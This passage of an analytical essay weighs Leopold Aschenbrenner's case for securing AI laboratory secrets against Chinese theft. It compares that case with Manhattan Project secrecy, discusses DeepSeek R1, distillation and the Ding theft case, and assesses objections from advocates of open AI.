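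The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it was made. DeepSeek had trained one of its existing models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training strengthened whatever had produced the better-scoring attempts. DeepSeek used no worked examples of reasoning to train the first version, R1-Zero, but the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some readable examples and further rounds of training. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which could save other laboratories from trying them.

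Other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of o1, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computing as training o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces others that a problem is worth attacking. As a second example, it cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

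R1 may not be a pure case of rediscovery. Lambert (2026) recounts in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning through OpenAI's paid service and using it. DeepSeek's researchers later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, though they acknowledged that the web text used for the underlying model would have included some AI-generated material. Even if OpenAI is right, DeepSeek got what it needed from a product on sale, which tighter security around OpenAI's research would not have prevented. Still, OpenAI had developed its method privately before September 2024, so secrecy gave it a longer lead than the 130 days between the two releases.

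### Graphite, uranium and chips

Germany could have known Fermi's figure and still lacked graphite pure enough for a reactor. Chinese AI laboratories are similarly short of advanced chips because of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch doubts that copied ideas can close a tenfold gap. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved further ahead. Some methods also save a larger share of computing on larger training runs, so the laboratories with the most chips benefit more from them.

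But a reactor does not work at all below a certain threshold, whereas AI training has no such threshold. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips can still train a useful model, and a method that gets three times as much out of those chips will give it a better one. Chinese laboratories could therefore benefit from stolen algorithms even with fewer chips, while Germany could not have benefited from Fermi's graphite measurement without pure graphite.

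The Soviet bomb is a better example for Aschenbrenner than graphite. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simple bomb would have been slow and expensive. The ore was good enough to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a more complicated design, which Soviet spies had supplied. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the failure to protect information undermined the effort to control materials. Similarly, export controls on chips are less effective if the methods for using chips efficiently leak.

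### What silence gives away

Secrecy can itself be a clue that secret work is under way. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals and found that papers on fission had disappeared, along with the names of the leading researchers. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Spies in Britain had already warned Moscow, but Flerov reached his conclusion from the journals alone.

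Silence from an AI laboratory reveals less than the physicists' silence did, because AI companies announce that they are trying to build extremely powerful AI. But their products disclose some of what they have learned. Once o1 was on sale, rivals knew that training a model to reason at length worked, and they knew roughly what kind of training OpenAI had used. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its best models to itself or to chosen customers, but it would give up revenue. This limits the comparison with 1940, when nobody had a reactor to sell and the physicists lost only credit by waiting to publish.

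### The forecast of June 2024

The 12 to 24 months that Aschenbrenner gave for key breakthroughs to leak to China ended in June 2026. He identified the breakthroughs only by broad area of research and did not say how anyone would recognise a leak.

The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was also setting up an AI company in China, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Aschenbrenner cited Ding's arrest as probably "the tip of the iceberg". But the files described chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. These infrastructure secrets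 were valuable, but Aschenbrenner was most worried about methods for training models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former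 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

In a newer case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an office and say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also say he copied confidential files, Moon (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. These allegations are unproved, but if true, they support Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security, though not his prediction about China.

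The laboratories tightened security during the forecast period. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, mainly for model weights, but said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and had moved some of its technology onto isolated computers. Both steps resemble Aschenbrenner's first stage but fall far short of the government-run security he wanted later.

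Chinese companies also found a way to learn from American models without entering a laboratory. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, which then scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

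Opinions differ on how much distillation matters. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to make a difference. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together may have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to improve their models meaningfully, but he doubts this was crucial. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without distillation. Epoch AI gives it more weight and guesses that it could narrow a tenfold computing gap severalfold. Both Epoch and Lambert agree that it cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

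Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. If their secrets had been kept and were as valuable as he claimed, Chinese models should by now be far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between proprietary models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. For each open-weight model, it found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

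Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers tuning their models to the public tests could explain the difference, and Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer than they are. American laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But all of these estimates are far shorter than the lead of several years that Aschenbrenner hoped secrecy would protect.

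Chinese laboratories could have kept up by stealing a method, rediscovering it, reading about it in a paper or training on a rival's answers. Their models would improve at about the same time in each case, so a short lag does not show which route they took. They could also have combined routes, for example by reading a paper, hiring someone who had used the method and filling the gaps with Claude's answers. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a laboratory's nationality is a poor guide to its access to secrets. Epoch AI's report that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs is slightly more informative. It suggests that they were not simply following stolen recipes, though they might have been testing stolen ideas.

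Aschenbrenner was right that a breakthrough of the kind he described would soon reach China. It took about seven months, less time than he had predicted. But no public evidence shows that theft was the reason, and DeepSeek's paper and Anthropic's accusations point to routes that his security plan would leave open. Still, the lack of a proven theft is weak evidence that none occurred. American and British intelligence did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, after the Manhattan Project had ended, and the public did not learn until 1995 that Hall had been one.

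## Objections from advocates of openness

The fourth step of Aschenbrenner's argument is that locking down AI research is worth the harm to open science. Most people who disagree are defending one of two practices. A laboratory can publish its methods, which lets others train similar models, or it can release a model's weights, which lets others run and alter the model without learning how it was made. DeepSeek did both with R1. A laboratory that does either can still guard against theft, since it can give away one model and protect the next. The White House took roughly this position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and called for help in protecting AI developers from hackers and insiders.

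An advocate of open weights could accept much of Aschenbrenner's first stage of security, which is aimed at spies and careless talk. They would still object to keeping methods unpublished and to the second stage, in which clearances and sealed offices would cut researchers off from one another.

### Whether secrecy can stop a determined state

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, seven weeks after *Situational Awareness*. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly defended. He thought it would probably leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best models while American start-ups and universities went without. He was making a general case for releasing weights and did not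 discuss Szilard.

Meta has not followed the essay consistently. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). In August it changed course again. It released an open model called Muse Glimmer, promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and published a new essay, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The new essay distinguished Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied Washington for help against distillation by rivals. These reversals suggest that Meta decides on openness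 model by model, with its competitors in mind, though they do not refute the 2024 argument.

Aschenbrenner accepts most of Zuckerberg's premise that AI laboratories have weak security. He cites a security expert who thinks that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thinks only something like a government project would bring the chance below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner adds that Google DeepMind, which he thinks may have the best security of any AI laboratory, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, where level 4 gives some hope of resisting the most capable states. Zuckerberg concludes from this weakness that secrecy is futile, but Aschenbrenner concludes that the laboratories have hardly tried it.

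Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow research. He argues that no laboratory will volunteer for a 10 per cent slowdown, because it would lose ground to its American competitors. But if all of them accepted it, the country would still be better off, because it would keep a lead built at 90 per cent of full speed instead of losing its whole lead to theft.

The comparison is less one-sided if theft would hand over only part of the research. Suppose American laboratories make 100 units of progress in a year and Chinese laboratories make 70 on their own, so the American lead grows by 30. If security slows the Americans to 90, the lead grows by only 20, so security leaves them further ahead only if theft would have given the Chinese more than 10 units. That threshold is low if the slowdown is 10 per cent, but Aschenbrenner chose the figure as an illustration and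 offers no estimate. His later measures, such as requiring several people to sign off before anyone runs code, would presumably slow research more than his early ones. He argues that laboratories should start now because a sudden crackdown later would slow them far more than a gradual tightening.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, described another drawback of secrecy in a September 1945 letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quoted in his interview with Grace. Bush expected that if America tried to close off its science, the Soviet Union would learn a good deal through spies, while Americans would learn little from Soviet work. America also could not hide science from the Russians without hiding it from most American scientists. Bush wanted to exchange only the underlying science, not the construction details and manufacturing processes, where he thought the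 secret of the bomb mainly lay. Aschenbrenner also separates the basic idea of a breakthrough from the details of implementing it, but he would keep both from outsiders.

### Errors and compartmentalisation

Bohr's principle that secrecy must never enter physics was partly a claim about method. Weart notes that even the 1930s scientists who worried most about how their work would be used believed that interfering with open criticism would distort science as well as slow it. Bothe's mistaken graphite measurement is a good example. American secrecy may have denied him one way to discover the error, and the German Army's need-to-know rules apparently denied him another by keeping Hanle's finding about boron from him.

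Szilard's most important secret, that graphite should sustain a chain reaction, came out of a visitor's criticism and a rival group's publication. As Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences*, in 1939 he, Fermi and Anderson found that uranium in water released more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that such a mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist visiting from Cornell, told them they were wrong because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less of it the uranium would absorb more. Placzek recommended helium instead, but Szilard began to think about graphite. Early in 1940 he read a paper by Joliot's group on a similar experiment with water. From their results he could work out what he couldn't from his own, that water came very close to working and that graphite should therefore succeed. He then wrote the reactor paper that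 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back.

Szilard later complained that secrecy had damaged the American project. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee came under the National Defense Research Committee, which adopted the security rules of the Army and Navy, including strict compartmentalisation. Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, was then under orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilard whether uranium-235 could be produced in substantial amounts. As a result, Szilard wrote in notes for his memoirs, "we failed to put two and two together", and no physicist could tell the government that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible. British physicists, who could talk to one another more freely, reached that conclusion first and passed it on in 1941.

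Szilard told a Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that compartmentalisation had caused a delay of eighteen months, according to Leviero's *New York Times* report from that day, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He said that Americans should have seen by the autumn of 1940 that a uranium-235 bomb was possible, and that they would then most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. In an Associated Press report of the same hearing, his "best guess" was that the first bomb would have been ready around the spring of 1944. He also said that security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who developed a better process by themselves.

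If he was right, compartmentalisation slowed the project by much more than 10 per cent. About 57 months passed between the autumn of 1940 and the first test in July 1945. Without an eighteen-month delay, the test would have come after 39 months, so the project ran at roughly two-thirds of its possible speed. In the earlier example, American laboratories slowed by that much would fall behind a rival making 70 units a year, even if the rival stole nothing.

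But eighteen months is probably too high an estimate of the delay caused by secrecy. The British conclusions reached Washington about nine months after the date by which Szilard thought Americans should have reached them, which explains only half the delay. Other obstacles also slowed the work. Wellerstein told Grace that the chairman of the American committee received the British report and did not share it, so a British visitor had to come over to find out what had happened to it. By Szilard's own account, work on uranium had also stood still for six months in 1940 because officials feared a congressional investigation if they spent heavily on the advice of foreigners and the research failed. That was closer to a failure of vetting than of compartmentalisation. Szilard was also in a quarrel with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who had kept him under surveillance.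 When security officials recommended stopping in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy. The chairman of the committee that heard Szilard's testimony suggested that Groves might wish to rebut it.

Even with these qualifications, the complaint matters because it comes from Szilard, whom Aschenbrenner holds up as a model. Szilard did not regret keeping fission results from Germany. But under both the 1939 plan and Breit's committee, trusted physicists could still read the withheld papers. This kind of arrangement is the best reply to Bohr because it keeps results from an enemy while leaving enough informed readers to find mistakes, whereas compartmentalisation removes those readers too.

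Aschenbrenner's plan might avoid the worst of Urey's problem, since it lets a larger group know the basic ideas, and the question Urey could not discuss was a basic one. It would help less with an error like Bothe's, which lay in a detail of how he burned his graphite. The plan also doesn't include a trusted circle across laboratories. Szilard's group could offer physicists credit for being first, but AI companies compete for customers and would need a better reason to show one another their methods.

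### Whether to spread the technology or contain it

Other advocates of openness worry less about whether secrecy works than about who would benefit from it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI. Zuckerberg also argued in his August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and he presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026).

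Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful models. They think such limits are very hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They also think the limits make society fragile, since a flaw in one of a few permitted models would affect everyone who depends on it. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, such as computer security, so that society can withstand harm from models that do get out.

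These arguments challenge the assumption that AI resembles a bomb. That assumption makes the comparison with Szilard attractive, though none of the arguments depends on him. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories' secrets guarded like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. But the United States keeps its bomber designs secret without hiding how to make steel or generate electricity, and most military technology combines an open industrial base with a few secret steps at the end. If AI is a general input like steel or electricity, a government could guard its military applications and leave most of the research open.

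Aschenbrenner replies that a sufficiently advanced model would itself be dangerous. He expects superintelligent systems to invent new weapons of mass destruction, and whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. He names Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, as well as China. He also notes that America works hard to stop small states from getting nuclear weapons, even though its own arsenal would remain far larger, because being ahead offers little protection against a reckless owner.

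The disagreement depends on how much damage one badly run state or group could do before others could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, which would give defenders time. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and produce weapons nobody has a defence against, a single leak could be enough to let such a state or group do great damage. But his reply is a stronger argument against releasing weights than against publishing methods. North Korea could use a finished model with relatively few chips, whereas a training method is of limited use to a country that cannot afford the training. Fermi's graphite figure was closer to a training method, since it was knowledge of how to build something, so the precedent is weak evidence for the danger Aschenbrenner's reply describes.

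### Whether secrecy feeds a race

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) draws a very different lesson from Szilard's career. The essay came out two years before *Situational Awareness* and concerns the letter Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt, not the graphite measurement. But it bears on Aschenbrenner's comparison more directly than anything Zuckerberg or LeCun has written, because it questions what the fear of a German bomb led to.

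Germany decided against a crash programme to build a bomb in June 1942, six months before the first reactor ran in Chicago. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the labour and materials were needed elsewhere. The Allies did not know this and kept racing. Belfield thinks they may have created nuclear weapons a decade early as a result. The United States also overestimated a rival in the late 1950s, when its analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

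Belfield argues that secrecy helped both mistakes persist. The 1961 estimate was classified above Top Secret. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter and left the Manhattan Project. Officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. Belfield still accepts that some secrecy is justified to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents.

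Readers of Belfield's essay raised good objections. One pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information available to the other scientists at Los Alamos, so secrecy cannot explain why they stayed. Another said the argument relied on hindsight, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start. A third noted that governments also underestimate their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet bomb to take ten years. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. Wellerstein's account also weakens the argument, because he doubts that the letter to Roosevelt much affected when the bomb arrived.

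The warning still fits part of Aschenbrenner's case. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped what advanced AI would mean and was not making its most extreme efforts to steal it. By his account, then, the all-out race had not yet begun. Moving American research behind military security could start it sooner, much as the silence of American journals persuaded Flerov that a bomb project was under way. But Belfield's main advice is to find out whether the rival is really racing, and that is easier now than it was in 1942. Americans can download and test the leading Chinese models, although they can't learn about a secret government project this way.

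Some critics of *Situational Awareness* make a broader version of the argument. They draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2023 examined how great powers had responded to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Cooperation tended to fail when governments treated a threat as a matter of national survival, as they did after 1945, when plans for international control of atomic energy collapsed. The critics fear that Aschenbrenner's language of winning and losing will undermine cooperation on AI in the same way. They do not examine the graphite story. They accept that better computer security and limits on the spread of weights may be useful as ordinary policy, but they object to handing AI to the national security establishment.

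Aschenbrenner answers that a lead makes caution possible. He thinks that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure a superintelligent system was safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. If China stole an AI system capable of doing AI research, even that short lead could vanish, and both sides would be tempted to skip precautions.

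This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the leader would use its lead to pause. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the German threat disappeared, and Belfield notes that the American missile build-up also continued after 1961. A lead allows time for a pause, but it does not give anyone the authority or the motive to order one. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the size of the lead. Public measures of the gap with Chinese models in 2026 mostly run from three to ten months, which leaves little room for a six-month pause.
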